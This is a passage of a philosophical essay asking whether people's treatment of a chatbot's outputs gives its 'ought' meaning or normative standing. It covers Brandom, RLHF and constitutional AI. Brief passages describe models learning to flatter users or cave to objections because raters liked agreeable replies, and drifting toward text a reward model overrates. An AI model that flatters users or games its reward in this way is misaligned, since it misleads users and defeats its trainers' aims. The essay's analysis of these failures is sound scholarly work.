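Brandom's theory supports an argument that the chatbot's outputs depend on people for any normative standing they have:

1. Normative statuses exist only where someone assesses performances as correct or incorrect.
2. People assess the outputs of language models.
3. Language models assess nothing, including their own outputs and what people say to them.
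4. Therefore, people confer whatever normative standing the outputs have.

The claim that statuses exist only where someone assesses performances makes the dependence constitutive. The conclusion would not follow if people's assessments merely caused the model to say "ought" more often. It is easy to show that people assess outputs in general, though nobody reads every one. The argument also assumes that only people and language models can assess performances.

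The disputed premise is that language models assess nothing. Chatbots produce sentences such as "That doesn't follow" and "I was wrong about the ring", and developers use some models to grade the outputs of others. Anyone who defends the premise has to explain why none of this counts as assessing. Whether a model can keep score in Brandom's sense depends on what scorekeeping requires beyond producing the right words.

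Even if we reject that premise, the chatbot would still depend on people, because Brandom thinks everyone's statuses depend on other people's attitudes. The user's commitments depend on her friends and family being able to hold her to them. If a chatbot did assess what she said, she and the chatbot could depend on each other, as two people do.

The conclusion is also about standing rather than meaning. A conclusion about what "ought" means in the chatbot's sentence would also require Brandom's view that a word's meaning consists in the norms for using it. Even on that view, English speakers could have established those norms by correcting one another long before the chatbot existed. People's responses to its outputs might then determine who is answerable for the sentence without giving "ought" its meaning.

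Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies Brandom's theory to language models and reaches a similar conclusion. He describes their outputs as candidate moves in the game of giving and asking for reasons, and says humans determine the normative standing of those moves. He considers exchanges between people and models asymmetric because only the people who receive an output enforce standards of correctness for it, only people bear commitments and accountability, and the output's practical standing depends entirely on whether and how people take it up.

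On this view, if the user rejects the advice, it has standing only as a move that she considered and discarded. If she never opens the message, it has no communicative standing. Fenoglio similarly describes a system of models with no people in it as a signal-processing pipeline whose outputs mean nothing until a person interprets them. Someone who accepted the rest of Brandom's theory could instead hold that people's general practice of relying on chatbots gives even an unread reply standing, just as the forgotten coin is still money.

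Fenoglio also concludes that although a user can judge an output to be wrong, the model has not made a mistake, because it undertook no commitment that could fail. On his account, what people call hallucination, the production of false or invented claims, is a mismatch between readers' standards and a process that never took on those standards. He also considers research by Ashery and colleagues in which conventions emerged among models that interacted with one another. He argues that these conventions are stable patterns that count as norms only if people take them up at some later stage of oversight, so they are not a case of models creating norms of their own.

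His argument about accountability is weaker than his argument about assessment. He says that when someone acts on an output, the legal and organisational consequences fall on the people who endorsed or deployed it. That is true, but it does not show that the system has no commitments, because one party can be liable for a commitment that another made. If a travel agent promises a customer a refund, the customer may sue the agency, but the agent has still made a promise.

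Fenoglio says that more capable models would not change any of this, because undertaking a commitment depends on one's position in a practice of reciprocal assessment, not on one's behaviour. In such a practice, others can challenge and sanction one's performances, and one bears the consequences of losing entitlements. He thinks no benchmark result could show that a model has this position, and he supports this with Kripke's argument that no fact about an isolated system determines its normative status. But that argument applies equally to an isolated human, and a chatbot in use is not isolated, since people constantly challenge what it says. It is harder to say whether the chatbot bears a consequence when it loses a user's trust, and whether it assesses the user in return.

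He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position, and rules out only that a machine could acquire it on its own. This is a strong claim that the position depends on how humans treat the system. It also means that the asymmetry could end without any change in the models if people treated them differently.

### Whether everyone could be wrong

If people's attitudes create norms, it may seem to follow that whatever everyone treats as correct is correct. Wu argues that Brandom's theory will have this consequence unless he shows that the norms governing concepts are objective. This would be especially unwelcome for moral words. Suppose everyone in a country thinks parents ought to beat disobedient children. If their agreement settled what parents ought to do, the first person to object would be mistaken simply because she disagreed.

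Brandom replies that no point of view settles what is correct, not even the whole community's. Each scorekeeper tracks what other people accept, and also what they are committed to given what she herself takes to be true. Suppose the user now accepts that half the ring was her sister's, but the sister has read their mother's will, which left the ring to the sister alone. In the sister's score, the user accepts that she sold a ring they shared, but she actually sold one in which she had no share. The sister can apply the same distinction between what someone accepts and what is true to herself and everyone else, since there might be a later will that none of them knows about. Anyone who keeps score can therefore understand the idea that all of them are wrong.

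The same distinction applies to what sentences mean. Brandom notes that asking whether a speaker was entitled to make a claim is fundamentally different from asking whether things are as she said. "Parents ought never to beat children" is compatible with "Everyone thinks that parents ought to beat disobedient children" but not with "Parents ought to beat disobedient children." On Brandom's theory, sentences that are incompatible with different claims differ in meaning, so a moral claim is not a claim about what people accept.

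This establishes that people who give and ask for reasons must distinguish being right from seeming right to everyone. It is less clear that it explains what being right consists in when everyone is wrong. If attitudes institute all normative statuses, a critic can ask what determines whether a dissenter's claim is correct before anyone agrees with her. Wu concludes that Brandom's account secures a weak kind of objectivity, but that this does not fit with Brandom's view that attitudes institute statuses. Jürgen Habermas also doubted that the account succeeds, and Brandom called his scepticism understandable in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*. *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity* recommends explaining objectivity through the conceptual realism of Brandom's later work instead, which holds that facts have relations of consequence and incompatibility whatever anyone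 thinks.

If Brandom's reply to the objection works, the way people treat the chatbot's advice can make it something that is right or wrong without making it right. A chatbot that pleased every user by recommending silence could then still be giving them all bad advice. If the reply fails, the theory implies that the advice can't be bad once everyone, including the critics and developers, is satisfied with it.

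### Circularity and MacFarlane's doubts

The philosophers Gideon Rosen (1997) and Anandi Hattiangadi (2003) question whether Brandom can explain norms by attitudes without circularity. Critics often put the problem as a dilemma, which the hut example can illustrate. If we describe the villagers' attitudes without normative words, by recording whom they beat and when, our finite record will fit many different standards and include some beatings that were mistakes or acts of spite. If we count only the appropriate beatings, we can pick out the right standard, but only by assuming a norm about when to beat people.

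Hattiangadi concludes that Brandom's middle way between explicit rules and regularities is no better than the theories he rejects. Brandom sets out this part of his theory in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, which *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls one of the most unsatisfactory in the book.

Brandom accepts that he has not explained norms in non-normative terms. He holds that norms can be explained only in terms of other norms, and he aims to explain meaning by starting from norms. According to *Making ‘Reasons’ Explicit*, the two primitive normative concepts in his theory are commitment and entitlement. He can fairly answer the charge that he failed to reduce norms to something else, since he never meant to. But he still has no account of how the first norms could have arisen among creatures that had none.

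That gap matters less for the chatbot than for the general theory. The chatbot's users already belong to a practice with norms. They could extend those norms to its outputs even if nobody knows how the practice began, just as people can decide that a new kind of pitch counts as a strike without knowing how baseball began.

MacFarlane's doubts concern Brandom's pragmatism, the view that theories of meaning must answer to facts about how people use language. He distinguishes a weak form, on which concepts such as meaning and truth get their significance from their connection with use, from a strong one. On strong pragmatism, the fundamental concepts of a theory of meaning can be defined in terms of use alone. The weak form gives no reason to prefer Brandom's theory to one based on truth, since asserting is as much something people do as inferring is. The philosopher Donald Davidson combined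 weak pragmatism with a theory on which a sentence's meaning lies in the conditions under which it is true.

To be a strong pragmatist, Brandom would have to say what commitment to a claim is without using the idea he is defining. MacFarlane tries several definitions:

- Being committed to a claim could mean being obliged to assert it and everything it commits one to. But each claim has infinitely many consequences, so nobody could meet that obligation.
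- It could mean being obliged to defend one's entitlement to the commitment when someone challenges it. But that definition uses the idea of being committed to the claim.
- Brandom suggests starting from the scorekeeper, who takes someone to be committed if she is prepared to impose sanctions. But she may impose them only if the speaker is not entitled to the commitment, and MacFarlane finds no independent explanation of that entitlement.

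Brandom's considered view seems to be that commitments and entitlements are just things to keep score with, like balls and strikes in baseball. In MacFarlane's notebook example, the players could stop saying "committed" and "entitled", speak only of red and yellow columns, and still be playing the same game. Writing a sentence in someone's red column would not in itself amount to saying she must do anything, though it could affect what other people may do to her.

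MacFarlane does not claim that every definition must fail, or dispute that people keep score, but his criticism weakens one reason for thinking that the chatbot's "ought" gets its meaning from people's assessments. If Brandom's basic concepts are no closer to what people do than truth is, a theory that explains the sentence's meaning by its truth conditions is still a serious rival. Its defenders could accept that people keep score on chatbots but deny that the sentence gets its meaning from the score.

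### Interpreters and participants

Someone can also attribute commitments from outside a practice. A woman who plays chess against a computer may say that it wants to protect its queen, because this helps her predict its moves. A biologist may say that a fox believes there is a mouse under the snow. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom treats such attributions as derivative, because the interpreter understands what it is for a belief to be correct and applies that standard to a creature or machine that does not assess anyone.

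He contrasts this with a community whose members attribute commitments to one another. An anthropologist may describe the community's norms, but those norms do not depend on her, because the members would go on holding each other to their claims if she left. Their thoughts and words have what Brandom calls original intentionality. In his view, a single creature could not have this by itself, because it comes from people interpreting one another.

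The anthropologist has to decide whether the members really are holding one another to claims or just making noises and hitting each other. If the answer depends on how she chooses to interpret them, their norms seem to depend on an outsider after all. In the book's final chapter, Brandom argues that to interpret people as making claims, she has to treat what they say as something that could be true, that could conflict with her own beliefs and that she might have to answer. She then relates to them much as they relate to one another, so that, in his phrase, external interpretation collapses into internal scorekeeping.

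People both study chatbots from the outside and treat them as participants. A researcher who labels ten thousand replies "moral advice" or "not moral advice" need not ask whether any of the advice is good. The user who asks why she ought to tell her sister, and changes her mind when the chatbot answers that half the ring was not hers, is treating it as a participant. On Brandom's account, her treating it as a participant is not enough, since members of a community have original intentionality only because they interpret one another. If the chatbot does not track what she is committed and entitled to, its commitments are as derivative as the chess computer's desire to protect its queen, however seriously she takes its reasons.

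## Whether grading in training gives a model norms of its own

During training, raters treat some of a model's replies as better than others, and the model changes as a result. The villagers in Brandom's hut example also treat some actions as wrong, and they punish offenders. This similarity suggests that grading might give a model norms. Whether it does depends partly on how much of the raters' judgment reaches the model.

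### From two replies to a new probability

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) divide RLHF into three stages. First, raters compare replies to the same prompt. Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores a reply to a prompt with a single number, the reward. Finally, a reinforcement learning procedure adjusts the language model to produce replies with high rewards.

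Suppose the user asks whether she has to tell her sister about the ring, and the model produces two replies:

- Reply A: "You ought to tell your sister the truth."
- Reply B: "She need never find out, so leave it."

If r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, the reward model's prediction about the raters is:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability that a rater chooses A over B is modeled as the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Rewards of 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B differ by 1, which gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, so if 73 out of 100 raters chose A, a difference of about 1 fits best. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit equally well, because only the difference matters.

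In the last stage, the procedure looks for the probabilities that maximise:

expected reward − β × KL(new probabilities, starting probabilities)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and the weight β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. Without the penalty, the model would drift towards whatever scored highest, including strange text that the reward model overrates.

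Real models can give an enormous number of replies, but suppose this one can give only A and B. It starts with a probability of 0.20 for A and 0.80 for B, and β is 0.5.

| Probability of A | Expected reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no change) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 1.00 (always A) | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The best probability for A is about 0.65. It comes from multiplying each reply's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The odds of A against B start at 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The difference of 1 in reward multiplies them by e^(1/0.5), about 7.39, which gives odds of about 1.85, or a probability of 0.65. If β were 1, the probability of A would rise only to about 0.40.

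Some developers leave out the reward model. In a method called direct preference optimisation, they adjust the language model directly from the comparisons.

### What the ratings leave out

The figure of 0.65 depends on the raters' choices, on how the model wrote before anyone rated it, and on a penalty weight that engineers picked. It is neither the proportion of raters who preferred A, which was 0.73, nor the model's confidence that the user ought to tell her sister.

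The calculation does not include the raters' reasons. One rater may have chosen A because half the ring belonged to the sister, another because secrets tend to come out, and a third because B sounded curt, but all three contribute the same data. A preference probability of 0.73 could come from a group in which most people firmly favour honesty or from one in which everyone hesitates.

Many comparisons contain more information than one. If raters also prefer curt honest replies to warm dishonest ones, the reward model can learn to separate honesty from tone. Developers can influence the raters' reasons too. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) says that developers tell raters to rank replies by explicit norms, such as truthfulness and harmlessness. But the training procedure uses only the rankings, and the rankings fit more than one norm, just as the woman's sums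 fit both plus and quus.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* raises a more radical objection. It describes language models as learning to predict tokens throughout training, where human feedback only helps determine which completion counts as correct. Any beliefs a model had would then be about statistical correlations between tokens, and any intentions would be to predict the missing token.

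This description doesn't quite fit RLHF. In the example, reply A became more probable because people chose it over B, not because it matched existing text. A critic can still say that the model has only acquired new probabilities, and Brandom's criticism of regularism is that a regularity is not a norm. But a neuroscientist could describe a child's moral education as changes in the strength of connections between neurons, and we would not conclude from this that the child has learned no norms. Arai and Tsugawa similarly warn against treating language models as systems that merely transform vectors. Whether the trained regularities amount to norms depends on the role they play, and an older theory of how children learn to speak tries to explain what that role must be.

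### Trainers and trainees

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who strongly influenced Brandom, thought that training could make a learner's speech conform to norms that the learner did not yet know. In "Language as Thought and as Communication" (1969), he distinguishes norms about what someone ought to do from norms about how things ought to be. An example of the second kind is that a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour. The clock can't obey this norm, but the norm implies that the people who look after the clock ought to keep it striking on time.

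Sellars thought that a child's first words fall under norms of this kind. A toddler ought to say "red" when someone shows her a ripe tomato and asks its colour. Her parents know this, so they praise her when she gets it right and correct her when she doesn't. She comes to speak as she should because they act on a norm that she cannot yet think about. Sellars argued that she could not have started by obeying rules of language, because she would have needed another language to understand them.

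The learner becomes a critic of speech when she grasps the norms herself. This requires her to think about words as well as things like tomatoes, and to see herself as able to influence how people speak. A four-year-old who tells her brother "That's not red, it's orange" because he has used the word wrongly is beginning to correct others as her parents corrected her. Later she may correct her parents, or teach children of her own.

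In RLHF, raters take the role of the parents. They have views about how advice ought to be, and training brings the model's advice closer to those views. A norm therefore applies to the model's output, as one does to the clock. The norm is the model's own in Sellars's sense only if the model grasps it and uses it to criticise what it and others say.

Chatbots already produce sentences like "That's not red, it's orange." Even if they learned to do this because raters rewarded criticism that sounded right, as a sceptic will say, that does not show that their criticism is still only a trained pattern. The four-year-old probably copied her first corrections from her parents, and it would be hard to name the day she stopped copying and started criticising.

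A clearer difference is that parents expect the child to become their equal. If she tells them they have been misusing a word, they may have to admit she is right. But when a model's reply contains an objection to the raters' guidelines, the raters follow those same guidelines in deciding whether to reward the objection.

### Responding to correction

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, draws on some of Sellars's ideas to ask what a speaker has to be able to do in conversation. He distinguishes norm conformance, acting in accordance with a norm, from norm participation, which involves treating the norm as a reason that people can give, ask for and challenge. A program that correctly captions photographs of tigers conforms to a norm. When a friend corrects someone for calling a large tabby cat a tiger, she can participate in the norm by looking again and withdrawing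 the claim, defending it, or asking why she should accept her friend's way of using the word.

On this view, children learn by taking part. Schlangen cites research by Golinkoff in which about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged 12 to 18 months led to some repair of a misunderstanding. Adults also have to settle which norm applies. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists call them fruit.

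Schlangen argues that an engineer who expects a sufficiently accurate system never to need correcting is assuming that developers could find a single correct set of norms in their data. Even "weed" has no such standard, because gardeners disagree about which plants to pull up, and people disagree at least as much about what they owe their sisters.

Schlangen argued that developers optimise image-captioning programs and language models such as GPT-3 for accuracy rather than for challenge and repair. RLHF can also train models for challenge and repair, since raters can compare two replies to an objection as easily as two pieces of advice. Today's chatbots defend what they have said, ask for clarification and withdraw claims.

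It is less clear what a chatbot is responding to when a user objects. Suppose a user says, "You're wrong, the ring was mine", and in a separate conversation she says the same thing but quotes her mother's will. A speaker who treats ownership as a reason should take the objection more seriously when she quotes the will. If the chatbot gives way just as quickly without the quotation, because raters liked agreeable replies, it has learned to conform to the raters' taste, and the norm about telling the truth may play little part in its reply.

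A system that responded to reasons would not meet all of Schlangen's conditions. He says organisations must take responsibility for the commitments of the systems they deploy, because the systems cannot suffer the consequences. More training in conversation would not make a system able to suffer them.

### Agreement as a standard of truth

Arai and Tsugawa give the ratings a larger role. They propose a consensus theory of truth for chatbots, in which people and the model establish what is true by interacting. On their account, the raters' preferences and the reward model determine which sentences the chatbot ought to produce, and a bad rating is a sanction, like the beating in the hut example.

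Arai and Tsugawa argue for this partly by showing how easily people can redirect a model. If developers replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably repeat the falsehood. If raters consistently marked down its ethical replies, it would probably begin to give unethical ones. They conclude that nothing guarantees that a language model represents the world.

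The examples show that a text-only model is connected to the world through people, but not that people's agreement makes its sentences true. Arai and Tsugawa say that people can distort the truths that reach a model, which makes sense only if apples are red whatever the raters say. The theory also has an unwelcome consequence for advice. If raters like hearing that they may do as they please, then "She need never find out, so leave it" becomes the correct reply.

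Brandom would not accept this consequence, because on his theory no community's agreement settles what is correct. Arai and Tsugawa could enlarge the group whose agreement matters to include users, critics and the sister. But that larger group could overrule the ratings given in training, so those ratings would no longer determine what is correct.

Arai and Tsugawa also try to answer Brandom's objection that regularities are not norms. Following recent work on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, they suggest that the same practice can look like a set of dispositions from outside and a set of norms from inside. A visitor watching a junction can predict that cars will stop at a red light, but the drivers treat the light as a reason to stop. In RLHF, the raters have the inside view, because they judge some replies to be better than others. Arai and Tsugawa have not shown that a model shares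 that view, because they leave open whether language models are rational agents who use concepts in reasoning.

### Functions that depend on how the world is

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that feedback can connect a model with the world as well as with its raters. Their argument concerns the model's internal states, and the published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets out two conditions that a state must meet to be about something:

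- The state carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire.
- A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Certain visual neurons meet both conditions. They respond to edges, and evolution favoured them for doing so. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there. Smoke without a fire doesn't misrepresent anything, because smoke did not evolve to indicate fire.

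Text can supply the information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a language model is another link in the same chain of testimony. The selection condition is harder to meet with pretraining alone, because the model succeeds whenever it predicts the next token, even if the sentence is false.

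*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that RLHF can change what counts as success for a model. When raters rank replies for truthfulness, a reply's reward depends on the facts. Training then preserves internal states that help the model produce true statements, and the model acquires the function of producing them, so a false statement counts as a failure. The model can have this function without succeeding often, just as prey animals can represent predators even though they often flee when none is there. A later blog post of the same name describes fine-tuning for norms such as factual accuracy as its most straightforward argument.

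If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, past ratings can be part of what makes a model's states be about the world, so the dependence is constitutive. But the model depends on a history of selection that people need not have carried out. A program that compared the model's weather reports with thermometer readings could provide the same kind of history, and no one would have to keep interpreting the outputs. They do not claim that such a model understands anything or has a conception of truth. The standard it acquires is more like the function of a heart than a norm that someone applies.

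One difficulty is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and annotations. Suppose all the raters wrongly believe that the law gives a mother's jewellery to her eldest daughter. A model that follows their belief will earn more reward than one that follows the law, and the two will earn the same reward where the raters are right. Across training, then, following the raters' beliefs earns at least as much reward as following the facts.

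Defenders can point out that a careful rater would look up the law, and that developers can check sums and programs automatically. But nobody can look up whether the user ought to tell her sister, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a moral fact for the rater to get right. If raters simply reward the advice they approve of, training selects internal states because they help the model win approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is therefore stronger for "gold" and "uranium" than for "ought".

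Fenoglio would reject the argument even for gold. He holds that representing something is a status that people confer within a practice of giving reasons, so it cannot be what makes such a practice possible. He is arguing against the AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposal to build systems around world models, internal models of how the physical world behaves. Any such model leaves things out, and Fenoglio says that nothing in the system determines which omissions are correct. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that the history of selection determines this without anyone conferring a status. RLHF is a poor test of which view is right, because its selection consists largely of people's assessments.

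### Text from models that nobody has graded

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, object that models without RLHF also produce what seems to be meaningful text. "Shakespeare was born in 1564" appears to be about Shakespeare even if nobody has ranked the model's outputs. They explain this by the model's sensitivity to its training text, since a model trained on gibberish instead of intelligible text would presumably produce gibberish. A model's sentences can therefore inherit their meaning from what people wrote. They expect the same to hold when a model invents a new name for something, though that case raises further problems.

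The objection is persuasive for "ought". A base model and a model tuned from it might both produce "You ought to tell your sister the truth." It would be strange if the sentence meant nothing when the base model produced it and became meaningful only after raters had graded the model's outputs.

Lederman and Mahowald read Coelho Mollo and Millière as claiming that current models refer to things essentially only if they have undergone RLHF. Coelho Mollo and Millière's claims in their 2023 paper are more cautious. They tentatively allow that examples in a prompt can set a standard of truth for a model, and that pretraining may be enough in limited domains. Their best example is a model trained only on records of games of Othello, a board game, which developed internal states that track the positions of the pieces.

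Lederman and Mahowald explain how a sentence can inherit a meaning, while Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how an internal state can have content that does not come from an interpreter. A base model's "ought" could inherit its meaning from the training text, and RLHF could then add a standard by which the model's advice succeeds or fails. The objection therefore counts against the view that ratings give "ought" its meaning, but not against the view that they give the model a function.

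### Grading against a written constitution

Developers can also have a model do the grading. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, introduced a method called constitutional AI, in which developers write a set of principles called the constitution. A model then receives a prompt, two replies and a principle, and picks the reply that fits the principle better. These choices replace the raters' choices in training a reward model, and the rest of the procedure is the same. In the 2022 version, people still compared replies for helpfulness, while the model graded them for harmlessness.

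The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is long and mostly explains the company's reasons rather than listing rules. Anthropic says that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies. The grader would need judgment to apply it to the advice about the ring. Anthropic asks Claude not to tell even white lies, but this norm covers Claude's own statements and does not settle whether the user should be honest with her sister. The grader would have to rely on more general passages about caring for users' wellbeing and respecting their right to decide for themselves, and these might favour different replies.

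People are involved in feedback between models, although Arai and Tsugawa say that no humans are present in it. They are right that nobody has to read replies A and B. If a grading model preferred A with a probability of 0.73, the calculation would be the same as before, and A would again rise to 0.65. But the grader learned what "honest" means from text that people wrote, and perhaps from earlier human ratings. Developers also read samples of the tuned model's output and can rewrite the constitution if they dislike the results. That rewriting is human treatment because it responds to the system's outputs. A constitution written before its writers saw any outputs is closer to the intention of a calculator's designer.

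Anthropic's constitution also leaves part of the standard to others. It says that it generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they ordinarily mean, without a special definition.

A written constitution does not remove the need for assessment, because someone has to apply it. Brandom gives the same reason for rejecting regulism. If the grader treats "respect the user's decisions" as "agree with the user", training will produce a model that flatters users, and nobody will notice the mistake until someone compares the grades with the constitution.

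Using a language model to grade replies against a constitution casts doubt on the claim that language models assess nothing. If the grader really judges that one reply fits the constitution better, the claim is false, and models can hold one another to standards that people wrote. If it only reproduces patterns in how people have judged, the assessors are the people who write and revise the constitution and check the grades.

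Two models could finish training with exactly the same weights, one after human ratings and the other after grading by a model. They would then be equally likely to give any piece of advice, so on a dispositional theory "ought" means the same in both. Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree that the models' internal states have the same content, provided that both training histories selected those states for carrying the same information. But anyone who holds that human ratings are part of what gives the first model's "ought" its meaning must say either that the word means something different in the second model or that it gets the same meaning there from another source. Users could not find out which of these answers is right by questioning the models.

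## Meaning taken from the language community, designers or readers

Some philosophers think a chatbot's "ought" gets its meaning from the people whose text it learned from. Others think the meaning comes from the chatbot's designers or its readers. Only some of these views give any role to how people treat the chatbot's outputs.

### Externalism and deference

The case for looking to the community comes from externalism, the view that what a person's words mean depends partly on things outside her mind. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have known and felt all the same things about the liquid they called "water".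 Putnam argued that the first man's word still referred to H2O and his double's to XYZ.

Putnam also admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on other people in his community who could tell the difference.

The American philosopher Tyler Burge (1979) gave a similar argument about beliefs. A man who has arthritis tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts this. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same aches and the same upbringing, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for ailments like the one in his thigh. His sentence would have been true there. So what he means by "arthritis" depends on how the people around him use the word.

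On Burge's account, what the man said was false before the doctor corrected him, because his word "arthritis" already applied only to joints. Its meaning depends constitutively on how the community uses the word, not on the doctor's or anyone else's response to his sentence.

Habits of correction may still matter more generally. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) say that externalism is true of our language partly because we tend to defer to experts when they correct us. If speakers ignored experts and paid no attention to where names came from, a different account would fit their language. They add that such habits could either make externalism true of a language or merely be evidence that it is. A chatbot that gives way to every user who objects does not have quite the same habit, since Burge's patient defers to his doctor as an expert, not to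 anyone who disagrees with him.

### The text a model learned from

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, respond to the common objection that a text-only model's words cannot be about the world because the model encounters only strings of characters. They argue that these strings have histories, since people wrote the sentences in a training text about particular things. This connects the sentences to people who used the words, whereas a sentence that ants happen to trace in the sand has no such connection.

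Mandelkern and Linzen's main example concerns the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. In Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye's version, from *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Lucy has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. But when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. She can refer to Peano because she learned the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model that learned "Peano" from text can refer to him in the same way.

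On this view, the meanings of a model's words depend constitutively on earlier human use, not on how people treat its outputs. A chatbot's "ought" would have its ordinary English meaning even if nobody had ever read its outputs.

One difficulty is that the model has to belong to the language community. Lucy only read a web page, but she already spoke English with other people, whereas nobody who wrote the training text ever got a reply from the model. If belonging requires acceptance by other speakers, then it matters whether humans treat the system as a speaker, though not how they respond to any particular "ought".

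Another difficulty is Kripke's requirement that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she heard it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very undemanding, since many speakers could not put it into words. They suggest that it would be a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They admit that they see no clear argument for or against models having this intention.

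Lederman and Mahowald avoid the problem by attributing to the model's sentences only derived meaning, which requires no intention on the model's part. If a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy is meaningful although nobody meant to make it. Sentences that nobody has written before are harder to explain. If a program picked single words at random from human text and happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would be a copy of a meaningful one, but Lederman and Mahowald think the whole would not be a sentence, because the words came together only by luck. By contrast, a program that swaps one name for another in an existing sentence might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program reliably keeps the grammar of the original. Language models reliably keep something broader, which Lederman and Mahowald call intelligibility,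 so a new sentence about the user's sister and the ring can inherit its meaning from old sentences about other people.

Internalists, who hold that a word's meaning depends on what is in the speaker's mind, reject the starting point of both accounts. Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models* gives an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning lies in a concept's role within a network of concepts is also internalist. On their view, neither earlier human use nor people's treatment of the outputs is part of what gives a model's words their meaning, since a model with the right network would mean the same things whatever its history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of relations fits too many things. The pattern that logicians use to define "and" also describes a circuit that turns on a light only when two switches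 are closed, but the circuit doesn't mean "and".

### Words with producers and consumers

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that philosophers should ask whether a language model's sentences meet the conditions for meaningful use of language. They have instead been asking whether its internal states meet the conditions for meaningful thought. The conditions for language use may be easier to meet, because a speaker uses a system of words that other people have already set up.

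Grindrod takes one account from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who thought that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Some people, the producers, can recognise the bearer and add to this information. Aristotle's pupils were producers for "Aristotle". Everyone alive today is a consumer, who relies on what others have passed down but still uses the name in the full sense. Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use. As evidence that they have taken in the information, he notes that models can tell that "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" mentions a person, a place and an organisation.

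The account fits "Aristotle" better than "ought". Producers are people who can encounter what the word refers to, as Aristotle's pupils did when they met him, and it is hard to say who has encountered an obligation in that way.

Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in one naming practice rather than another, since many names have several bearers. Grindrod drops this condition, and mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that events after someone uses a word can help settle what it referred to. Suppose a chatbot says "Aristotle was rich" without context, the user asks about his yacht, and the conversation turns to Greek shipping. On a view like Michaelson's, the name could have referred to Aristotle Onassis all along because of the later exchange. Grindrod offers this only as one option, but it would make an output's meaning depend constitutively on how people respond to it.

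The other account, by the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, explains the meaning of words in terms of why people keep using them. People keep saying "It's raining" partly because hearers who believe it take an umbrella, which is useful to them and often to the speaker too. Millikan calls an effect of this kind a stabilising function. A sentence performs its function by corresponding to a state of affairs, as a bee's dance corresponds to the location of nectar. A particular use of a word has its meaning because it descends from earlier uses that served the function, and the speaker need not have any special state of mind.

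Grindrod argues that a language model's outputs belong to this line of descent because the model has analysed so much text that it has become sensitive to the reasons people use a word where they do. The word's function therefore helps explain why the model chooses it, though Grindrod grants that it explains a person's choice in a different way. The ant's trail does not belong to this line, because a word's function plays no part in explaining why the ant walked that way. A simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one picks up too little of the word's function for that function to explain its choices.

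Hearers' responses matter a great deal on Millikan's account, but they are mostly responses to what other people have said. If chatbots keep telling millions of users what they ought to do, users' responses could change the function of "ought" in English. That change would affect everyone's use of the word and would take much longer than a conversation.

### What the designers intended

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that a chatbot's words refer because its designers meant it to answer questions with true sentences, and succeeded. Its first example is an automated bank email that begins "Message for SAMUEL", sent to an account shared by a father and son who are both called Samuel. The name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. The arrangement that the bank, its programmers and its customers set up determines which one. Similarly, a thermostat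 can display a truth, such as "The temperature is 70.3 F", without intending anything.

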